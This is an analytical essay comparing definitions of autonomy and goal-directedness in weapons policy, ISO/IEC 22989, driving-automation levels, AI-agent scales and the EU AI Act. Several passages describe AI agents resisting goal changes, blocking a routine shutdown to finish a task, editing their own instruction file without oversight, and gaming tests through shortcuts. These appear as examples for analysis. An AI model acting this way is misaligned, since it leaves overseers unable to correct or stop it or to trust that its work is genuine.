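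Many drones also have a procedure to follow if they lose their radio link, such as circling, climbing or returning to base. If the software picks one of these according to fixed conditions, the drone selects a course of action but does not compose one. It therefore fails the American requirement to "compose and select", but the British phrase about deciding among alternatives would not exclude it by itself.

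A route planner receives a destination, a map and the travel time for each road. One common method keeps a list of junctions with the shortest time found so far to each. It repeatedly takes the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with, works out the times to that junction's neighbours, and stops when the nearest one left is the destination. If the route over a bridge takes 40 minutes and the route through a tunnel takes 45, the planner chooses the bridge. If an accident adds ten minutes to the bridge route, it chooses the tunnel, even though nobody wrote a rule about accidents on the bridge.

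This planner composes and selects courses of action to reach a goal, and the Defense Science Board gives planning systems as examples of autonomy at rest. But it also follows a rule that permits no deviation, which is to take the nearest junction next. The American contrast therefore works only if "prescriptive rules" are rules that fix the action, such as "turn left at the church", and not rules for choosing an action, such as "take the quickest route". Under the British definition, which does not make this distinction, the planner is automated because anyone who knows the method and the travel times can calculate the route. The planner fits NATO's definitions of both automated and autonomous systems, because it follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome and also finds an optimal way to a goal.

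A traditional chess program considers each legal move, each possible reply, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score against good replies. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side produces around 1.5 million sequences. The programmers supplied the goal of checkmate and every rule of the search, but they usually have to run the program to find out what it will play.

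Under the British definition, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity is predictable but its individual actions are not. A chess program behaves in much the same way, but it counts as automated under that definition because it lacks human-level understanding of a situation. It fits NATO's definition fairly well, since it pursues a goal within the rules of the game by making moves its owner may not foresee. It fits the American definition less well because it has no information about itself or anything beyond the chessboard.

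Whether a machine chooses its own means is a better test of goal-directedness than whether it operates without a human. A mine fails this test because it makes no plan, while a route planner that finds a new route after an accident passes under the American wording. The test is a worse guide to danger, since a chess program plans a great deal without harming anyone and Phalanx needs little planning to fire on an aircraft.

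### What understanding adds to search

Searching for a plan requires a description of the situation, a set of possible actions, and a goal that determines whether a plan has succeeded. The route planner and the chess program both receive the goal in a form they can use directly. A commander's order seldom comes in that form, and the British requirement concerns converting the order into a goal the machine can use.

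For example, a commander might send a drone to watch a bridge because she wants a warning if enemy vehicles cross the river. Shelling then destroys the bridge, and the vehicles start to use a ford two kilometres upstream. A program that searches for the flight path with the most camera time on the bridge will still plan a route for filming the ruins. A system that understood the intent would move to the ford, or at least ask whether it should. It would also need to account for limits the commander left unsaid, such as not crossing a neutral border to get a better view.

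"Understanding" adds something to search, and an inspector could test for it by giving the system orders whose literal wording conflicts with their purpose. The tests would have to be new to the system, since an engineer who anticipated a particular test could write a rule for it.

It is less clear that understanding must be a different kind of process from search. A program could list the purposes that might lie behind an order, estimate how probable each one is, and score every plan by how well it serves them:

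*score of a plan = sum over possible purposes of (probability of the purpose × value of the plan for that purpose)*

Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.8 to the purpose "warn of vehicles crossing" and 0.2 to "record the state of the bridge". Staying at the bridge is worth 0 for the first purpose and 10 for the second, so it scores 2. Moving to the ford is worth 10 and 0, so it scores 8, and the program moves. Every step follows a rule, but the probabilities are hard to choose because they depend on wide knowledge of what people usually want and why they give the orders they do.

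Taddeo and Blanchard took the British wording to refer to cognitive capabilities that AI systems lacked in 2022 and were very unlikely to gain. That forecast looks less certain now that language models routinely infer what people mean from loosely worded requests. But the British wording required human-level understanding, and the ministry never specified how to measure it or which human to use for comparison, though a new recruit and an experienced staff officer would read the same order quite differently.

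The British definition also reserved its special category for weapons that can recognise when an order no longer serves its purpose, which could lead them to stop. This was awkward for safety, because a weapon that selects targets without this ability may keep attacking after the order has stopped serving its purpose, yet it was classed as merely automated.

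## Changing its own goal, and the scales of automation

The strictest stand-in criterion is the ability to change one's own goal. A drone that finds an ingenious way to watch a bridge does not meet it. Neither does one that works out why its commander wanted the bridge watched and flies to the ford instead, because it still serves the commander's purpose. The main international vocabulary for AI reserves "autonomy" for machines that can change their goal or their intended setting, and grades all others by how automated they are.

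### The definitions in ISO/IEC 22989

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called by its number, 22989, defines terms for other standards to use. European standards bodies have adopted it.

In this vocabulary, a system is *automated* if it "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions. It is *autonomous* if it can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without "external intervention, control or oversight". It is *heteronomous*, or governed from outside, if such intervention, control or oversight constrains its operation. An *AI agent* is an automated entity that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and "takes actions to achieve its goals".

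An AI agent can therefore pursue goals without being autonomous. The standard also defines a task as an "action required to achieve a specific goal", and planning as computation that combines actions to reach a specified goal. In both definitions, the goal is already set. The route planner from the previous section fits the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy, but under this standard it is only automated.

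Suppose an investor tells a program to double a sum of money within the law. The program studies markets, invents a new kind of insurance, hires people online to sell it and negotiates with the regulator. Nobody intervenes for two years. The program is still an automated system if it cannot change its goal or its intended domain of use. A regulator who used "autonomous" in this sense to decide which systems to oversee would miss it.

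The three categories also leave a gap. A space probe that has lost contact with Earth is not autonomous if it cannot change its goal, but it is hard to call it heteronomous when nobody can intervene, control it or oversee it. Another difficulty is that the standard defines an AI system as producing outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", so a system that replaced its objectives with ones no human had defined would arguably stop being an AI system when it became autonomous.

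bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, asks how a machine's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. It points out that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others. The German academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it can reach a "predetermined goal" without human control or detailed programming, and the US standards institute NIST refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". Control engineers have a similar tradition. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a system is autonomous "with respect to the set of goals" that it can achieve by itself under a given set of uncertainties, so nobody can assess its autonomy until someone has fixed the goals.

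The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation uses "autonomous mobile machinery" for machines that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. A driverless warehouse truck can therefore be autonomous in EU law but automated in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, so its manufacturer may need both words.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition in full but misreads it as an example of defining autonomy by "the absence of human oversight", which leaves out the condition about goals. The paper's own six-level scale ends with an "autopoietic" system, one that modifies or replicates itself. Such a system need not change its own goal, since a program can rewrite its code to run faster while pursuing the same goal, and a computer worm can copy itself without changing what it does.

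ISO and IEC are working on two amendments. The first, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2025), is a draft on generative AI that went to a vote between August and November 2025. It adds terms such as "foundation model" and "prompt" but does not change the definitions of autonomy, automation or AI agent. The committee in charge, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), set a publication target of 26 October 2026 for the draft, and the European edition is due in March 2027. The second, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (ISO/IEC), was added to the committee's programme in October 2025 with no stated subject.

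### Levels of driving automation

The levels below autonomy in the ISO/IEC standard closely resemble an older scale for cars. That scale is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, an association of engineers. It is the source of phrases such as "a Level 4 car". Both scales have levels 0 to 5, and the ISO/IEC scale adds autonomy as a level above them.

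| Level | Cars (J3016) | AI systems in general (22989) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the driving | An operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | The car steers or controls its speed, but not both | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | The car does both while the driver watches the road | Some functions run by themselves under outside control |
| 3 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over on request | The system works by itself, with someone ready to take over |
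| 4 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions and reaches safety by itself if something fails | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | As Level 4, but wherever a person could reasonably drive | The system performs its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | No such level | The system can change its own goal or domain of use |

J3016 grades a car by how much of the "dynamic driving task" it performs. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to other road users. It excludes what J3016 calls strategic functions, such as scheduling the trip and choosing destinations and waypoints.

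A Level 5 car therefore executes a task in the ordinary sense. A passenger names an address, the car drives there and the job is finished. Route planning does not affect the grade, even though it is the part of the journey most like working out the means to an end. Most Level 5 cars would plan their own routes, but one that needed a person to enter every turn in advance would still be Level 5.

The level also depends on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, not on how well it drives. A system that steers and controls speed stays at Level 2 if the manufacturer requires the driver to watch the road, even if the system covers a thousand kilometres without a mistake. This makes the levels useful for deciding who must pay attention, which is what most people want from the scale, but a poor measure of what a machine can do.

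J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". It explains that robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but that it later became a synonym for "automated". The broader usage makes it unclear whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside entities for important functions. J3016 adds that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. That is true of today's cars, but the argument is too broad, because a machine that changed its own goal would also run on algorithms.

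Similar scales use the word "autonomous" freely. In the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, a machine at the highest of four levels "acts fully autonomously under all conditions". People can only decide whether to use it and perhaps enter basic settings, such as a vehicle's destination. The examples are high-frequency trading and robot vacuum cleaners. A vacuum cleaner whose goal was set by someone else can thus reach the top of this scale while falling short of autonomy on the other.

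Leaving out the destination works well for a private car but less well for a taxi fleet. Between fares, the company's software might send a driverless taxi to a railway station, without a person naming that destination, because trains arrive there at six and passengers will want lifts. The trip still serves the company's goal of earning fares, so a machine that selects its own destination has not necessarily changed its own goal.

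### Aircraft and weapons

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, for instance by marking the runway on a pilot's display. At Level 2 the person and the AI work as a team. Level 3 covers systems that decide and act mostly by themselves. The agency called Level 3 "more autonomous machine" in its first AI roadmap, in 2020, but renamed it "advanced automation" in its 2023 roadmap. The new name fits the ISO/IEC vocabulary better, since an aircraft can fly itself without choosing its own purpose.

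The agency's scale uses goals to divide Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach that person's own goal, and the division of work is fixed. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and can change who does what as they go. A collaborating system might propose diverting to another airport and revise the plan with the pilot when she objects. The scale again uses human supervision to divide Level 3, according to whether a person can still step in. This order makes sense for certification because a pilot who discusses goals with a system is there to stop it.

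China proposed a very demanding five-part test for lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper for the UN weapons talks. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to terminate once started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. Finally, it must evolve by learning from its surroundings and expanding its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

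The last condition resembles the ISO/IEC criterion because in both cases the machine goes beyond what people planned for it, but a machine can gain capabilities without changing its goal. A weapon that taught itself to recognise camouflaged tanks could exceed its makers' expectations while still attacking only tanks, as it was ordered to do. If a weapon switched its targets from tanks to ambulances, its goal would have changed even if it had learned nothing new.

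China's definition also requires a weapon to meet all five conditions, so one with an off switch falls outside it even if it meets the other four. Hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not switch off and that attacked regardless of the target. The definition therefore has the weakness that Article 36 found in Britain's, since a state that promised to give up such weapons would lose almost nothing. In a 2022 paper, China kept the five characteristics for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a class of "acceptable" ones, which could be highly autonomous but would remain under human control. China thus separated what counts as autonomous from what to ban, which it had treated as one question in its 2018 paper.

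### Scales for AI agents

Language-model agents have led researchers to design further scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role:

- As an *operator*, the user makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help.
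- As a *collaborator*, the user plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences when the agent, which now leads, asks for them.
- As an *approver*, the user only answers requests for permission, for example before a risky step.
- As an *observer*, the user watches and can stop the agent, but the agent does not ask for anything.

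The same coding agent can operate at several of these levels. A developer who approves each change to a file is an approver, while one who switches off approvals and reads the log afterward is an observer. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may run in a given environment. To help set that level, testers could measure the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a required standard of performance.

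The scale is practical because an inspector can see which controls the user has, but it has little to do with goal-directedness. The invoice sorter runs without requesting input or approval, so its owner counts as an observer, and it ranks much higher than a capable research agent that checks each step with a scientist. Feng and colleagues could fairly reply that the scale is for agents and that the sorter isn't one.

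An earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues (2023), is based on the AI's role instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces the scale's middle level, where the AI is a collaborator and there is "interactive coordination of goals & tasks". An AI therefore gains some influence over goals halfway up this scale, whereas the ISO/IEC standard reserves power over goals for its top level. The two scales are compatible if the person can veto the AI's proposals, because the AI is then not changing a goal without outside control. But the comparison suggests that influence over goals comes in degrees, which a single top level cannot express.

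Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put autonomy and goals on separate scales. Their autonomy levels adapt J3016 by replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. According to *Defining AI Agents*, an agent at the fourth level can perform all tasks by itself in certain circumstances and is overseen by the principal in others, while an agent at the fifth level needs no oversight or control.

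Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other three dimensions are efficacy (how far an agent can affect its environment), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and goal complexity. An agent scores higher on goal complexity if it can break a complicated goal into subgoals and pursue several goals at once. They profile systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless cars.

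A profile of this kind would capture the investor's program, which the ISO/IEC definition misses. The program would score high on all four dimensions even though its final goal never changed. Goal complexity differs from goal-directedness, however, because it concerns how elaborate a goal an agent can handle, not how persistently the agent pursues it. A homing missile, for example, persistently pursues a very simple goal.

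### Subgoals and final goals

Any machine that plans will change some of its goals. A *subgoal* is a goal that a system adopts to help it reach another, and a *final goal* is one that serves no further goal. Suppose a woman asks a travel assistant to get her to Lyon by noon. The assistant adopts the subgoal of booking a seat on the 7.10 train. When the railway cancels the train, the assistant drops that subgoal and looks for a coach.

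The ISO/IEC definition of autonomy refers only to a system's "goal", so readers have to infer that it means the final goal. If changing an intermediate goal without intervention were enough, every route planner would be autonomous, and the ISO/IEC criterion would be one of the loosest instead of the strictest.

Some accounts of autonomy fall between the two readings. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), an autonomous system's functions include "choosing among possible goals the most appropriate ones" for the circumstances, and then planning how to achieve them. A delivery robot does this when it chooses between recharging and taking a parcel upstairs, although its designers supplied both goals and the rule for ranking them. The robot chooses a goal as well as a means, but it does not replace its purpose.

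An experimenter can often distinguish a subgoal from a final goal by making the subgoal useless. If a friend drives the woman to Lyon the night before, an assistant for which the seat was only a means will stop looking for one. If it keeps booking seats, either the seat has become a final goal or the program has a fault.

This works only once the experimenter has decided how to describe the final goal. Suppose the woman's meeting in Lyon moves to a video call and the assistant cancels the journey. The assistant has abandoned its goal if that goal was to get her to Lyon, but it has only dropped a means if the goal was to have her attend the meeting. The self-learning thermostat raises the same problem when it lowers its target from 20 degrees to 17 on weekdays because the house is empty. It has changed its goal if the goal is a temperature, but not if the goal is to keep the residents comfortable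 at a low cost. An inspector, like the observer of the mouse and the cheese, can always describe the goal more generally, and under a general enough description no machine changes its goal.

The criterion becomes usable if the inspector decides beforehand how to describe the system's goal, most simply by using the goal that a person assigned or the maker documented. A system would then be autonomous if it could, by itself, start pursuing an outcome unrelated to or in conflict with that goal. The result would depend on wording, so a thermostat might be autonomous if its manual gives the goal as 20 degrees, while an identical one would not be if its manual gives the goal as comfort. For more consequential machines, a regulator could require makers to state the goal at a set level of detail.

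Even then, the criterion would detect only changes of goal. A coding agent that aims from the start to pass the tests, when its developer wanted a working program, has the wrong goal but has never changed it, so it counts as automated.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect strongly goal-directed systems to usually keep their final goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system that judges actions by a fixed goal will usually judge changing that goal to be a bad action. Imagine a warehouse program that scores every option by the number of parcels delivered. It predicts that it will deliver 1,000 a day if it keeps this goal and 700 if it switches to saving fuel, so it rejects the switch, however much the fuel would have been worth. The argument assumes a system that evaluates its own future in this way, and few present machines do so consistently. Where the argument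 applies, a system able to change its goal might never do so, and a test that waited for a change would then miss that ability.

Part of a language-model agent's goal is text that the agent may be able to edit. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions from the project folder when a session begins. An agent with permission to write to that file can add a line such as "treat speed as more important than readability", which will then steer its later sessions. In a literal sense, such an agent can modify its own goal, and it does so without oversight unless a developer reviews the change. Making the file read-only would remove this route to autonomy without changing the model.

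## Objective, intended purpose and narrow task in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the words "objective", "purpose" and "task", each with a different function, but it does not grade machines by how much control they have over their own goals. A code of practice under the Act adds the term "goal-pursuing". Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market.

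| Notion | What it describes | Who settles it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | An AI system | The developer, or someone who observes the system | Part of the definition of an AI system |
| Intended purpose | An AI system | The provider, through its instructions and advertising | Largely decides whether the system is high-risk |
| Narrow procedural task | An AI system with a sensitive use | The provider, subject to official checks | Can exempt the system from high-risk duties |
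| "Goal-pursuing" | A powerful general-purpose model | The developer, without a stated test | Something to consider when looking for large-scale risks |

Under the Act, every AI system has an objective, yet the code lists goal pursuit among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous.

### Explicit and implicit objectives

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may keep learning after its release but need not.

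The Act's wording follows the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, which replaced the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives". That phrase had appeared in the OECD's 2019 definition and in the European Commission's first proposal for the Act in 2021. A machine that replaced its objectives with ones no human defined would therefore still be an AI system under EU law, though arguably not under the ISO/IEC standard, which kept the older phrase.

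The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain both explicit and implicit objectives. Explicit objectives are "clearly stated goals that are directly encoded by the developer", for example as a cost function to minimise or a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They can arise from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

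The guidelines give no method for deducing a system's objective. Suppose a video site trains a program to recommend the videos people are most likely to click on, and angry videos get the most clicks. Someone watching the program could deduce that its objective was to get clicks, to keep people on the site or to spread anger. Researchers have proposed ways to choose between such descriptions, but the guidelines mention none of them. The guidelines also do not specify whether an inspector should change the program's surroundings or only observe the program.

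This gap matters little in practice, because the requirement that a system have an objective excludes almost nothing from the Act. The European Commission assumes that AI systems have objectives, and when it gives examples of ordinary software that the Act does not cover, it never gives the lack of an objective as the reason. The autonomy requirement also excludes little, since a program that needs a person to type in every input is still autonomous enough if it produces the output by itself.

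The capacity to infer, which the guidelines call "indispensable", is the main feature that separates AI from other software. A database that lists everyone who bought a certain product last month only follows fixed instructions, so it falls outside the definition. A spam filter meets the definition because it learned from emails that people had labelled. By the same reasoning, the invoice sorter comes under the Act only once a language model reads the suppliers' names.

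However, inference is a poor guide to whether a system is goal-directed. The guidelines exclude a traditional chess program from the definition because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. Yet the chess program searches through possible futures for a way to win, while the spam filter only labels emails one at a time. The guidelines also seem inconsistent here, since they elsewhere count "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, so a route planner could fall inside or outside the definition.

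Language-model agents do not fit neatly into the two categories of objective, explicit and implicit. The score that developers use in training is explicit, and an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends towards but nobody has stated is implicit. A user's request to "make the failing tests pass" is neither, because the user has stated it but the developer has not encoded it. A lawyer would probably treat the request as part of the system's input and describe the objective as carrying out users' requests, but that description is too general to distinguish a coding agent from a travel assistant.

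A broad definition is still reasonable at this stage. Because it includes implicit objectives, a provider cannot escape the Act by arguing that nobody wrote an objective down. Being an AI system also brings few duties by itself. According to the guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act.

### Intended purpose

The Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documents. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context.

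The European Commission uses a company's virtual assistant to illustrate the difference between a system's objectives and its intended purpose. The assistant's objectives are to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and to fail rarely. Its intended purpose might be to help a certain department with certain tasks, which could require documents of a certain length or format and questions within the department's field. The purpose also depends on factors outside the software, such as the data people give it and how it fits into customer service. An assistant that accurately reports last year's price list has met its objective but does not help a sales team that needs this year's prices.

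A system's objective and its intended purpose can each change without the other. Suppose the provider offers the same assistant to personnel departments for comparing job applications with job requirements. Its objective is still to answer questions about documents accurately, but its intended purpose now includes recruitment, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. If the provider instead retrains the assistant on employees' ratings, and it learns to give answers that please them whether or not they are true, its objective changes but its stated purpose stays the same.

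For uses such as recruitment, the high-risk rules start from the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose depends on everything the provider says about the system. If the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. If advertisements show the system choosing between job candidates, a sentence in the terms of service ruling out recruitment does not exclude that use from the intended purpose.

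This makes the criterion demanding for companies that sell general-purpose agents. An agent that can read documents, search the web and send emails could screen job applicants, assess claims for benefits or mark exams. Its provider has to either exclude such uses clearly in all its materials or accept the duties that come with them. If the provider excludes recruitment and a customer then adapts the agent for it, the customer may legally become the provider and take on those duties.

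Human involvement, the main criterion in the weapons texts, barely affects this classification. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer cannot change what a system is for, so adding one does not make a high-risk system low-risk. The AI Act requires human oversight once it has classified a system as high-risk, so it does not reward a provider for adding a reviewer who approves everything.

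In EU law, a machine cannot change its own intended purpose, as an autonomous system in the ISO/IEC sense might, because the purpose consists of what people have said about the machine. Suppose a provider sells an agent for arranging job interviews, and the agent starts rejecting applicants it rates poorly. Its intended purpose is still to arrange interviews. The provider classified the agent before putting it on the market, and the agent's later behaviour does not change that classification, although it would give the authorities good reason to re-examine the product.

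### The narrow procedural task

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. AI systems intended for these uses are high-risk by default, so their providers have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management and data governance. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
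- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job.

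The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its examples of a narrow procedural task include a system that sorts school applications by the level of education applied for, without judging whether the applicants are suitable, and one that detects incomplete forms so that an office can send them back.

The most detailed example concerns visa files. A system may scan the documents, convert them into searchable text, put them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides some documents, labels them "useful" or "less useful", ranks them in a way that evaluates them, suggests a next step, or assesses whether an applicant is credible. An official who sees a bank statement labelled "less useful" may not read it properly.

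A preparatory task must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can take place during it. A system that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim could count as preparatory because it does not evaluate the claim. It would no longer qualify if it recommended a decision on the claim.

In EU law, an AI system that performs a "narrow procedural task" still has goals, because the 2025 guidelines describe a system's objectives as the goals of its tasks. This includes an AI system that sorts files into fixed folders, work similar to the invoice sorter's. Programs that only follow fixed rules do not need the exemption for such tasks because they are not AI systems.

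The draft measures narrowness by how far a system's output can affect a decision about a person, regardless of how the system produces that output. A language-model agent that files visa documents could be exempt even if it tries one way after another of reading a smudged page until it succeeds, which is fairly goal-directed behaviour. A simple statistical model that gives each applicant a credibility score would not be exempt, though it makes no plans and never retries. This protects applicants better than judging systems by how goal-directed they are.

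Providers could easily abuse the exemption if they could divide a system into small parts and claim the exemption for each one. For example, a university could use one program to copy exam results from application forms into a table, a second to sort the applications into folders by range of marks, and a third to open the folders for an admissions officer, starting with the highest marks. Together these programs rank the applicants, even though each does only a small task.

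The draft therefore treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It extends this rule to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of a case. The UN text on autonomous weapons addresses the same problem with the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of components.

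The rule is especially important for language-model agents, since almost any assignment breaks down into steps such as opening a file or copying a date. If each step counted as a separate task, an agent that chose whom to hire could pass as a long series of narrow procedural tasks. Because the rule depends on what the steps achieve together, it comes closer than anything else in the Act to classifying a machine by its goal. But that goal is still the provider's intended purpose for the system, even if the agent's behaviour tends towards a different outcome.

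The draft is less clear about how far the rule reaches. Under one paragraph, the rule applies only if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition for agents. Read literally, it would make a duplicate detector for visa files high-risk merely because an agent had called it up. The later paragraph also cites an earlier one by the wrong number, which belongs to a paragraph about natural persons. The later paragraph was probably meant to summarise the first, and the Commission could fix it by repeating the condition.

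Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must record their reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the assessment, order corrections, and impose penalties on a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

These details may still change. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation ran until 23 June. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expected a final version before the high-risk duties took effect, and thought authorities would use the guidelines as a benchmark even though they are not binding.

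The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The EU has postponed the duties, which gives the Commission more time. The amending law was published on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as machinery follow on 2 August 2028.

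### "Goal-pursuing" in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other companies build products on. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. Companies choose whether to sign the code. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to official technical standards, but that only such standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

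An appendix to the code lists possible sources of systemic risk. It separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods and using tools. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and lawlessness. The eighth propensity listed is "'goal-pursuing', harmful resistance to goal modification, or 'power-seeking'".

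The list does not explain what "goal-pursuing" means. The quotation marks may signal caution, since the list also puts them around "hallucinate" and "colluding", words that describe people more naturally than software. "Resistance to goal modification" has no quotation marks, although a model can only resist a change to its goal if it has one. The word "harmful" seems to apply only to the resistance, so the list appears to include goal pursuit whether or not it is harmful.

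The appendix is a guide to possible sources of risk, and listing a tendency there does not make it unlawful. Signatories list the risks that their model might pose and use the appendix to help examine where each could come from. They must also always consider four risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

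According to the code, loss of control may emerge from misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification or power-seeking, among other things. This second list omits goal pursuit but includes resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, which appear in the same item as goal pursuit in the first list. The drafters may have thought that a model's pursuit of a goal threatens human control only if the model also resists correction or gathers power. The omission could equally be an editing accident, since the list is not presented as complete.

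The lack of a definition matters most for measurement, because a developer cannot tell whether goal pursuit has increased without first deciding what counts as goal pursuit. The code requires developers to test for propensities using state-of-the-art methods and to guard against models that behave deceptively during tests. They must also reassess their safety plans if they have reason to think that a model's propensities have changed enough to undermine those plans.

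### Assigned and unassigned goals

One way to reconcile the Act with the code is to separate the goals that people assign from those that nobody assigned. An AI system's objectives would then be what people set it up to achieve, and a "goal-pursuing" model would be one that works towards its own ends. Under this distinction, a model would be a hazard if it tried to prevent its replacement by a newer version, but not if it tried to fix a bug because a developer asked it to.

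This reading explains why the code groups goal pursuit with resistance to goal modification: people will most need to change a model whose goal differs from what they want. Experiments on language models have also looked for unassigned goals, so developers could try to test for them.

However, this reading does not fit the Act's own definition very well. The Commission accepts that implicit objectives can arise from training data or from interaction with the environment, without anyone having chosen them. An ordinary AI system may therefore have goals that nobody assigned. Some of these are harmless. For example, a translation program that learned from formal documents may tend to make every letter sound formal.

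It also means "goal-pursuing" adds little to the code's list, because a model that works towards an end nobody gave it will usually be misaligned with human intent, which is the first item. This objection is not decisive, because the list has many overlaps, such as including harmful deception separately from misalignment with human values.

Subgoals are a more serious difficulty. Nobody tells the travel assistant to book a seat on the 7.10 train, but the booking serves an assigned goal, so it seems reasonable to treat it as assigned too. If an engineer tells an agent to finish a long calculation by morning, however, the agent might block a routine shutdown that would interrupt it, and that also serves the assigned goal. Under this reading, an agent that people cannot switch off is acceptable if every subgoal of an assigned goal counts as assigned, even though the code's section on loss of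 control is about such agents, while the train booking is unacceptable if subgoals count as unassigned.

An assigned goal can also cause trouble when a model pursues it too literally. For example, when researchers told GPT-5 to pass impossible tests, it took shortcuts. A developer in that position would object to the means, since the goal was the one assigned.

A better explanation is that "objective" and "goal-pursuing" describe different things. A system can have an objective without doing much to reach it. The spam filter's objective is to label emails correctly, but if spammers change their wording, it mislabels their messages and doesn't try another way to catch them. A coding agent whose first repair fails will usually try a second. "Goal-pursuing" naturally describes this persistence, which varies by degree and is close to what "goal-directedness" means. Every AI system can therefore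 have an objective, while only some models have a strong tendency to pursue goals.

A source of risk can also be useful. Customers pay for persistence, and a coding agent that stopped after one attempt would be of little use. The code's list of capabilities likewise includes using tools and learning new tasks, which developers advertise as strengths. There is still some force in the objection that persistence doesn't belong among the propensities, because most of the others listed, such as bias and unreliability, are plainly faults.

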